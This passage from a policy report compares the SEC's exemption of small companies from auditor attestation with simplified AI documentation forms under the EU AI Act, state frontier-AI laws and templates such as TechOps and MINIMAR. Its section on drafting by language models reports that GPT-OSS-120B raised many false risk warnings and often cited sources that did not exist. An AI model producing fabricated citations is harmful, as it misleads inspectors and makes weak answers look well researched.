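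The exemption looks much more costly on Ge and colleagues' figures than on the SEC's, largely because the two count different losses. The SEC's two amounts cover errors and fraud that come to light. Ge and colleagues' $719 million covers companies that performed worse, perhaps because managers were making decisions with bad information. The SEC cites research finding that companies that fixed weaknesses in their inventory tracking later had higher sales and profits. A company that never fixed them might lose money for years without restating its accounts.

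*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, by McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, compared companies below the revenue threshold with those just above it after the 2020 change. It found no evidence that the exempted companies got worse relative to the others on reported weaknesses, misstatements or unusual gaps between profit and cash. Few exempted companies kept paying for the check voluntarily, which suggests that most did not think it was worth the money.

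This is the best evidence that the exemption did little damage, but it would probably not have revealed a loss as small as the SEC forecast. About 3% of low-revenue companies that still had the check later materially restated a given year's accounts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 3.5%, researchers would need about 20,000 annual reports on each side of the threshold. Only about 6,000 companies file on the SEC's domestic forms, and most are far from the threshold.

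The number of reported weaknesses is also hard to interpret, because the exemption removed the outside check that might have found them. If controls got worse and managers became less candid, that number might not change. The SEC expected any harm to develop slowly, since companies would keep the systems and training they had already paid for.

Earlier studies also disagree. Most of those the SEC reviewed linked the auditor's check to more reliable accounts, but two, covering 2007–2013 and 2007–2014, did not, and one of these linked it to less reliable accounts. Auditors also miss many problems. GAO cites a 2023 study in which 66% of companies that restated their accounts had received a favourable opinion on their controls before the problem became public.

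Simple comparisons of restatement rates reveal little about the exemption's effect. In 2014–2016, an average of 2.5% of small exempt companies made a material restatement each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that had the outside check. Newly listed companies, which are also exempt, had a higher rate of 4.0%, but this may be due more to their youth than to the exemption.

People also disagree about how much the savings help companies. Abigail Allen, an accounting researcher, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that section 404(b) had harmed innovation, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. Commissioner Allison Lee, who dissented from the 2020 exemption, argued in the SEC's *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements* that investors might demand a higher return from companies that skipped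 the outside check, which could cancel out the savings.

Despite this uncertainty, the SEC has proposed a much wider exemption. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) describes a plan to require the check only of companies with a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* gives the SEC's estimate that 80.8% of companies would be exempt, though they hold only 6.5% of the total public float. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected that limited disclosure would become the permanent default for most companies, when Congress had designed the relief for new companies to be temporary. The SEC was still holding meetings on the plan in November 2026, according to its *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026).

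An exemption that covered companies under $75 million in 2010 could soon cover most of the market. The European Union has already extended its simplified form once, from SMEs to small mid-caps, so people who design such forms should probably not assume that only tiny firms will use them.

### How far the comparison applies to AI documentation

The accounting exemption kept companies' written answers but removed the outside check on them, whereas the European form would shorten the answers and leave outside checks as they are. Ge and colleagues' estimate is therefore mostly about whether answers are true (t), while a shorter form would first affect which questions developers answer and in how much detail. The 3.5-point difference is not a sound estimate of how much information the European form would lose.

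The comparison is closer for AI systems used in hiring, education and credit, whose developers already assess their own compliance, much as the exempt companies do. If 5.8% of companies would wrongly report effective controls even with an auditor checking, some small developers will surely do the same with nobody checking. This is another reason for a short form to keep the test results.

The SEC forecast that 15% more of the companies would have ineffective controls, but only 3.5% more would misreport them. It therefore expected losing the outside check to change how companies ran their controls more than what they told investors. A developer might likewise stop running a test once the form no longer has a field for the result. This is only a forecast, and an auditor's visit is a stronger incentive than a question on a form, so deleting a field could have a much smaller effect.

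Accounting researchers have a large advantage because their field has an agreed measure of error. Accounting standards determine what a company should have reported, and a company that finds a serious mistake must publish a correction. Researchers can count these corrections and estimate their cost. AI documentation has no comparable standard for deciding when a developer's statement that "accuracy was similar across age groups" is wrong, and no public series of corrected files to count. Even with corrections to count, accounting researchers have disagreed for more than a decade, so a quick answer for AI documentation seems unlikely.

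The people who bear the risk also differ. An investor can demand a lower price for shares in an unchecked company, or spread money across many companies so that the savings on fees help cover the occasional loss. A job applicant rejected by a faulty CV-screening tool gets no share of the developer's savings and usually cannot choose a different tool. An exemption whose savings outweigh its losses could therefore be justified for shareholders and still be unfair to applicants.

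One simple remedy could also be used in AI documentation. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) recommended that the SEC consider making companies disclose whether they had obtained the auditor's check. Since April 2020, the annual report form has had a box for this. Two credit rating agency representatives told GAO that a voluntary check would raise their confidence in a company's accounts, while a third said it might make no difference. An AI form could include a similar box, which a developer could fill in within seconds, to show whether anyone outside the company had tested the system.

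### State AI laws that exempt developers by revenue

Some American states excuse smaller AI developers from writing certain documents, rather than just shortening the form. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

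| California's requirement | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Basic report when releasing a model, including intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report of critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Published framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
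| Published summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | No | Yes |
| Fines under the law of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The smaller developer still has to say what its model is for, but it doesn't have to summarize whether it tested the model for catastrophic risks or what it found, which would be more revealing. Incident reports are also useful, but they come after something has gone wrong. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, including those at smaller frontier developers, so a warning could still reach the authorities even if no document contains it.

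New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Developers with less revenue need not publish a framework. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. General laws, such as those on fraud and discrimination, still apply to developers of any size.

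The 40-person company with a CV tool does not train frontier models, so the frontier rules do not cover it and these thresholds matter little to it. The thresholds do affect a company that has raised enough money to train a very large model but still earns little from it. Such a company resembles the biotechnology firms that the SEC exempted in 2020, but the SEC's reasoning does not apply to catastrophic risk. The SEC could argue that a company with little revenue has less revenue to misstate, and its data showed that such companies restated their accounts less often. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon does not depend on how much its developer earns.

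The Illinois audits will be the closest AI equivalent of section 404(b), because only large developers will have an outside check. Researchers could try to compare developers on either side of the size threshold, as McCallen and colleagues did, but very few companies train models of this size. Researchers would also first have to agree on what counts as an error.

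## What existing short templates keep and drop

California exempts smaller frontier developers from writing certain documents, while the European form will probably let small firms write less. Until the Commission publishes that form, the templates developers already use are the best available clue to what it might contain.

The sepsis predictor, the device recalls and the three audits suggest nine fields to look for in a short template:

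- the target variable and how the developer measured it
- the origin and collection of the data
- external validation
- subgroup results
- the uncertainty of the results
- known failure modes and foreseeable misuse
- conditions for stopping use
- monitoring and incidents
- changes since testing

### The templates

A long template is a useful comparison for the short ones. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) published free templates in *TechOps* for documenting data, models and finished applications under the AI Act. They wanted enough detail to certify a system, and criticised many earlier templates for giving up technical depth to stay simple.

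One of the worked examples for TechOps covers a model that outlines a customer's body in photographs so that an online clothes shop can recommend sizes. The model works well regardless of gender and skin tone, but slightly worse for some body shapes. Anyone who builds on it can learn this from the documentation and test the whole system on those customers. However, researchers had already measured the weakness, so the example does not show that TechOps would lead another company to find such a weakness.

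MINIMAR, the short medical template on which Epic's sepsis brief scored well, dates from June 2020. The American Medical Informatics Association published it for studies of AI in health care (*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines’ Adherence in Nephrology*). Its 21 items cover the study population, patient demographics, and the model's design and evaluation (*Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains*).

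*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposed an even shorter format, a one-page "model facts" label for doctors and nurses on when to use a model's output and when not to.

The closest official example is the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It consists of tick boxes, figures and short descriptions. Most of the descriptions have a recommended length, and these lengths add up to about 3,000 words. Writing that much would take a little over three hours at the speed the Hugging Face employee wrote model cards, not counting the figures or finding the information.

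The form is part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025). Companies that sign the code must record all the information listed on the form, but they can use a different layout. The requirement does not cover free open-source models that meet certain conditions, unless they are classed as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act.

### Nine fields compared

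In the table, "specific" means a developer cannot answer fully and truthfully without giving the information. "Vague" means a broader question covers the subject, but a truthful answer could leave the information out. The ratings are judgements based on the full text of the EU form and on published descriptions of TechOps and MINIMAR, whose detailed prompts may cover more.

| Field | TechOps | MINIMAR | EU form |
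|---|---|---|---|
| Target variable and how the developer measured it | Specific | Vague | Specific |
| Data origin and collection | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| External validation | Vague | Specific | Vague |
| Subgroup results | Specific | Vague | Absent |
| Uncertainty of results | Vague | Vague | Absent |
| Known failure modes and foreseeable misuse | Specific | Absent | Vague |
| Conditions for stopping use | Vague | Absent | Absent |
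| Monitoring and incident record | Specific | Absent | Absent |
| Changes since testing | Specific | Absent | Vague |
| Total specific / vague / absent | 6 / 3 / 0 | 2 / 3 / 4 | 2 / 3 / 4 |

MINIMAR and the EU form each ask specifically for two of the nine fields, compared with six for TechOps. Each short template therefore keeps a third of what TechOps requests if vague questions count for nothing, and five ninths if they count as much as specific ones. These shares are calculated as if all nine fields were equally important, which they are not.

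The short templates were also written for different purposes. MINIMAR is for research papers, so it has little reason to cover monitoring. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every way other companies will use it. The templates' designers may have chosen sensibly, but a regulator who used either template for CV-ranking tools would lose most of the fields that exposed the failures in the audits.

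Data origin is the only item for which all three templates have a specific field, and Epic's briefs nearly always described the training data. No template has a specific field for the uncertainty of the results or the conditions for stopping use, and both were rare or missing in Epic's briefs.

Leaving out uncertainty saves very little work. Suppose a company tests its CV tool on nine applicants over 55 and the tool judges eight of them correctly. The company can truthfully report 89% accuracy for that group, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to almost 100%. Anyone who can calculate the accuracy can calculate the interval in a minute, and an inspector can see from it that the company has hardly tested the tool on older applicants.

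The model facts label and Hugging Face's template both group their contents under broad headings. The table shows where each field would go. The list of the label's sections comes from *Accelerating health system innovation*, an account of Duke University's work on hospital models.

| Field | Model facts label | Hugging Face template |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable, data origin | Summary, or mechanism of the risk score | Training |
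| External validation, subgroup results, uncertainty | Validation and performance | Evaluation |
| Failure modes and misuse | Warnings | Uses, limitations |
| Conditions for stopping use | Warnings | No section |
| Monitoring and incidents | No section | No section |
| Changes since testing | Name, locale and version | No section |

A heading gives developers a place for the information, but few of the cards on Hugging Face had a limitations section. Neither template has a heading for monitoring. This may not matter much at Duke, where a committee of managers, doctors and nurses monitored the hospital's own sepsis tool. A hospital that buys a model from a small company has no such committee at the seller and would need to ask who, if anyone, is monitoring the model.

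### What the EU form reveals about general-purpose models

The EU form includes a question about any methods the developer used to detect unsuitable data, such as child sexual abuse material, with a recommended answer of 400 words. A question about whether anyone had tested those methods might have exposed the weak filter behind LAION-5B, but the form does not include one. LAION could therefore have answered truthfully by describing only its keywords and automated filter.

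The form has no field for test results. A developer must describe how it chose its test data, but not how the model performed on them. By contrast, it must report the energy used for training to two significant figures, if it can estimate this. Models with systemic risk have further documentation duties under another chapter of the code, so the lack of test results probably matters most for less powerful models, including those from smaller companies.

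A developer can easily answer the question on uses without mentioning a danger, because the answer can cover either intended or restricted uses. A company that lists translation and customer support has answered the question completely, even if it knows that its model is bad at ranking people.

Companies that build on a general-purpose model see less of the form than the authorities can. They receive the broad categories of data source and a description of how the developer cleaned the data. Only authorities can see the developer's measures against bias and the reasons for its design choices, and they have to request them. A company that builds a CV tool on the model can ask for other information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits. Under the code, the developer must normally reply within 14 days, but it can protect its trade secrets.

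Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with a bank's software developers and compliance staff in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The company that sells the finished recruitment system must show that the system complies with the Act, even though it may struggle to get the necessary technical information from its supplier. A short form could let the company record the date of its request and that the supplier had not answered. An inspector would then know whom to ask.

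### Why vague questions are worth little

Suppose a company's CV tool often rejects good applicants over 55. The table gives invented answers that would be true but would not reveal the problem.

| Vague request | True but uninformative answer | Specific request |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the tool's accuracy | "95% on our test data" | Error rate in each age group, with the number of people tested |
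| Describe human oversight | "A recruiter makes the final decision" | Whether recruiters see rejected CVs, and how many they restored last year |
| Describe your monitoring | "We review performance regularly" | Date and results of the last check, and the result that would make you withdraw the tool |
| Describe any changes | "We update the tool every quarter" | Changes since the last test |

The answers in the middle column, like the stock warnings on Hugging Face, would be the same whether or not the tool had the problem. The requests in the right column are only a few words longer, and a company that has never run the tests can write "not tested".

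*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the law's general requirements into checks of this kind. For human oversight, for example, an assessor should confirm that a person can take control of the system at any time. For accuracy, the assessor should check whether the model's confidence matches its performance. A model that reports 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time.

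Buscemi and colleagues distinguish controls, such as procedures and logs, from tests of how a system behaves. All seven of their checks on human oversight are controls, while five of their seven checks on robustness are tests. A company could pass the oversight checks without showing that its staff ever catch a mistake. Human review can fail, as it did when doctors reviewed the health-care algorithm's scores and barely changed its racial bias. A short form that asked only about procedures would be quick to fill in, but a company could answer every question well and still sell a bad tool.

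Some template items collect specific details but not the ones needed to judge safety. MINIMAR has items for the age, sex and race of the patients in a study. A developer could report that 8% of the patients were over 85 without reporting how well the model worked for them.

Even this basic information is often missing. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* checked 40 studies against the MINIMAR list. All 40 described the population and the source of the data, but only 60% gave the patients' ages and only 37.5% gave their sex. The reviewers applied the list afterwards, so researchers who had to complete it as a form might have reported more.

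A single sentence can contain a specific warning. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* includes a one-page fact sheet for a model that predicts which patients will die in hospital. According to the sheet, staff should not use the model to decide who gets priority for intensive care or to limit anyone's treatment.

The model learned from patients who had received treatment. Some of them survived because of intensive care, so similar patients can appear to be at low risk. In an earlier pneumonia study, a model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used such a score to ration beds might refuse the patients who needed them most.

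The developers decided they needed a fact sheet after talking to staff about how the predictions might affect their decisions. A field for foreseeable misuse could prompt a small company to have the same conversation with a few customers. That conversation would cost much less than a clinical study.

### What TechOps's test users found hard

Lucaj and colleagues revised their templates after interviewing 15 people, most of them researchers and developers in industry. Two had a legal background, and the other 13 did not know what documentation the AI Act required.

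Seven participants worried that the templates' breadth would overwhelm someone who worked on only one task. Eight worried about repeating information across the three templates. Lucaj and colleagues responded by marking the parts of the application template that people could take from the other two. This helps most in a company with separate data and model teams, but in a four-person start-up the same person probably has to write all three documents.

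The participants also had trouble with particular fields:

| Difficulty | Response from Lucaj and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Two did not see why they should record hyperparameters, the settings used in training | Explained that these can help reveal bias |
| One found it hard to predict inappropriate uses | Added examples |
| Two did not know how to avoid disclosing trade secrets | Explained how to describe a model without its fine-tuning strategies or optimisation methods |
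| Three might have to describe work that others had done, such as processing purchased data | Added guidance on what to document |

A short form could probably drop most hyperparameters if it kept subgroup results and the target variable. Lucaj and colleagues justify listing hyperparameters with the example of a loan model whose developers tune it only for overall accuracy, so that it approves too few people from marginalised groups. This is not a very convincing reason for small firms to list them all, because an inspector could detect the problem more directly from each group's approval and error rates.

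The advice on trade secrets is reasonable, but a company might stretch it to omit what its model optimises for, by treating that as part of the optimisation method. For the health-care algorithm, this would have hidden that it predicted costs, which the auditors needed to know to explain and correct the bias. A form could avoid this by requiring the target variable while allowing the company to withhold the optimisation technique.

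Lucaj and colleagues noticed that people in finance and banking were more aware of the need for early documentation than people in start-ups. They concluded that smaller firms lack the resources to adopt good practices early. Participants also said that commercial compliance products were too expensive for such firms. The conclusion is plausible but rests on very little evidence, since only two participants worked in finance or banking and the study does not give the size of anyone's company.

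Many of these difficulties would remain on a shorter form. People wanted to know what to write, why it mattered and how much they could keep secret. Lucaj and colleagues therefore added explanations and examples, which made the templates longer but presumably easier to complete. Five participants found TechOps easier to follow than more abstract templates such as datasheets. The study did not measure how long it took to fill in a template or whether a reader could find a fault in the completed template.

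### How the Commission drafted another simplified form

In November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire under another part of the Act. That part requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services and some other organisations to assess, before using certain high-risk systems, how those systems could affect people's fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). The Commission's AI Office wrote the questionnaire with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights.

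According to *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems*, the template for this questionnaire should help organisations comply "in a simplified manner", the same phrase that Article 11 uses for small developers' technical documentation. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), which lists what an assessment must contain, and guides organisations through it with questions.

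Those required contents include the groups of people the organisation's use of the system is likely to affect, the specific harms they could suffer, and what the organisation will do if those harms occur. The last is close to a condition for stopping use, which the short templates mostly lack. The organisation must also update its answers when they become inaccurate.

This is modest evidence that the Commission takes simplification to mean asking clearer questions without dropping any subjects. A form for small developers that took the same approach would keep every element of Annex IV. But the questionnaire is still a draft, and it is for organisations that use AI systems. Most of these organisations could not answer detailed questions about how someone else built the systems.

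The law also saves work by letting organisations refer to a data protection assessment they have already written. If a small developer could likewise attach its test reports to the simplified form, it would not have to summarise them, and the inspector could check the original figures.

The Commission invited organisations to try the draft on one of their own systems and said it would look for a mix of sizes and uses. The public can give feedback until 15 January 2027. A similar trial of the form for small developers would show which questions they found confusing, but not whether an inspector could spot a problem from the answers.

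### Drafting by language models

If a language model can write most of the documentation, long forms take little effort to complete and small firms have less need of short ones. Automation works best when the software copies facts that already exist. Five of the TechOps participants wanted automation suited to their own work, and Lucaj and colleagues thought developers would record information mainly if their tools captured it while they wrote code. Test dates, version numbers and incident logs suit this approach, and automatic records are likely to be more accurate than someone's memory months later.

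Asking a model to describe a system's risks is less reliable. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) rewrote the descriptions of 200 cases from a database of real AI incidents as though nothing had gone wrong yet. They added 120 cases that paired a system with a risk that should not apply to it. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and their own software, also called LITMUS, which searches the web for evidence for and against each risk.

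| Software | Wording of the claim it assessed | Real risks missed (of 200) | Unrelated risks wrongly accepted (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | "Is a risk" | 1 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | "Is not a risk" | 0 | 55 |
| LITMUS | "Is a risk" | 4 | 33 |
| LITMUS | "Is not a risk" | 23 | 11 |

GPT-OSS-120B almost never missed a real risk, but it also warned of many that did not apply. If a developer asked it about a long list of risks and one in ten applied, 71% to 80% of its warnings would be false alarms at these error rates. The resulting text could be as uninformative as the copied risk text on Hugging Face, even though it would be newly written. The model also often cited sources that did not exist, which could waste an inspector's time or make a weak answer look well researched.

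LITMUS cites real pages from its searches, but its conclusions can still be wrong. One case involved Zillow, a property company that closed its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions. LITMUS retrieved research describing accurate house-price models and ruled out poor performance as a risk. A developer who relied on that answer would have left out the risk that led to the closure, and an inspector checking the citations would have found them genuine.

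These results may make current models look worse than they are. GPT-OSS-120B is well behind the best models of late 2026, which probably invent fewer sources. ChatGPT wrote the 120 unrelated cases, and some of the risks in them may be real.

Better language models still cannot report results that nobody has measured. A model can suggest from a description of a CV tool that the tool might be biased against older applicants, but it cannot give the error rate for applicants over 55 unless someone has tested the tool on them. AI agents can now do much of the programming for such a test, which reduces the cost of testing as well as of writing documentation. But the company still needs enough older applicants in its data and a reliable record of which of them were suitable for the job.

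Automatic drafting could also make a document look complete but be less useful. In the invented example at the start, developers filled in 40% of the full form and half of their answers were true and specific, so 20% of the fields were useful. If software fills in every field, 20% of its answers must be true and specific to match that, and the inspector has to find them among two and a half times as many answers.

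Drafting software could save much of the time spent on writing without removing any fields, but it would do less to reduce the time spent on testing. Whether it removes the cost argument for short forms therefore depends on how much of the 50 hours per system that the Commission hopes to save would be spent on writing.
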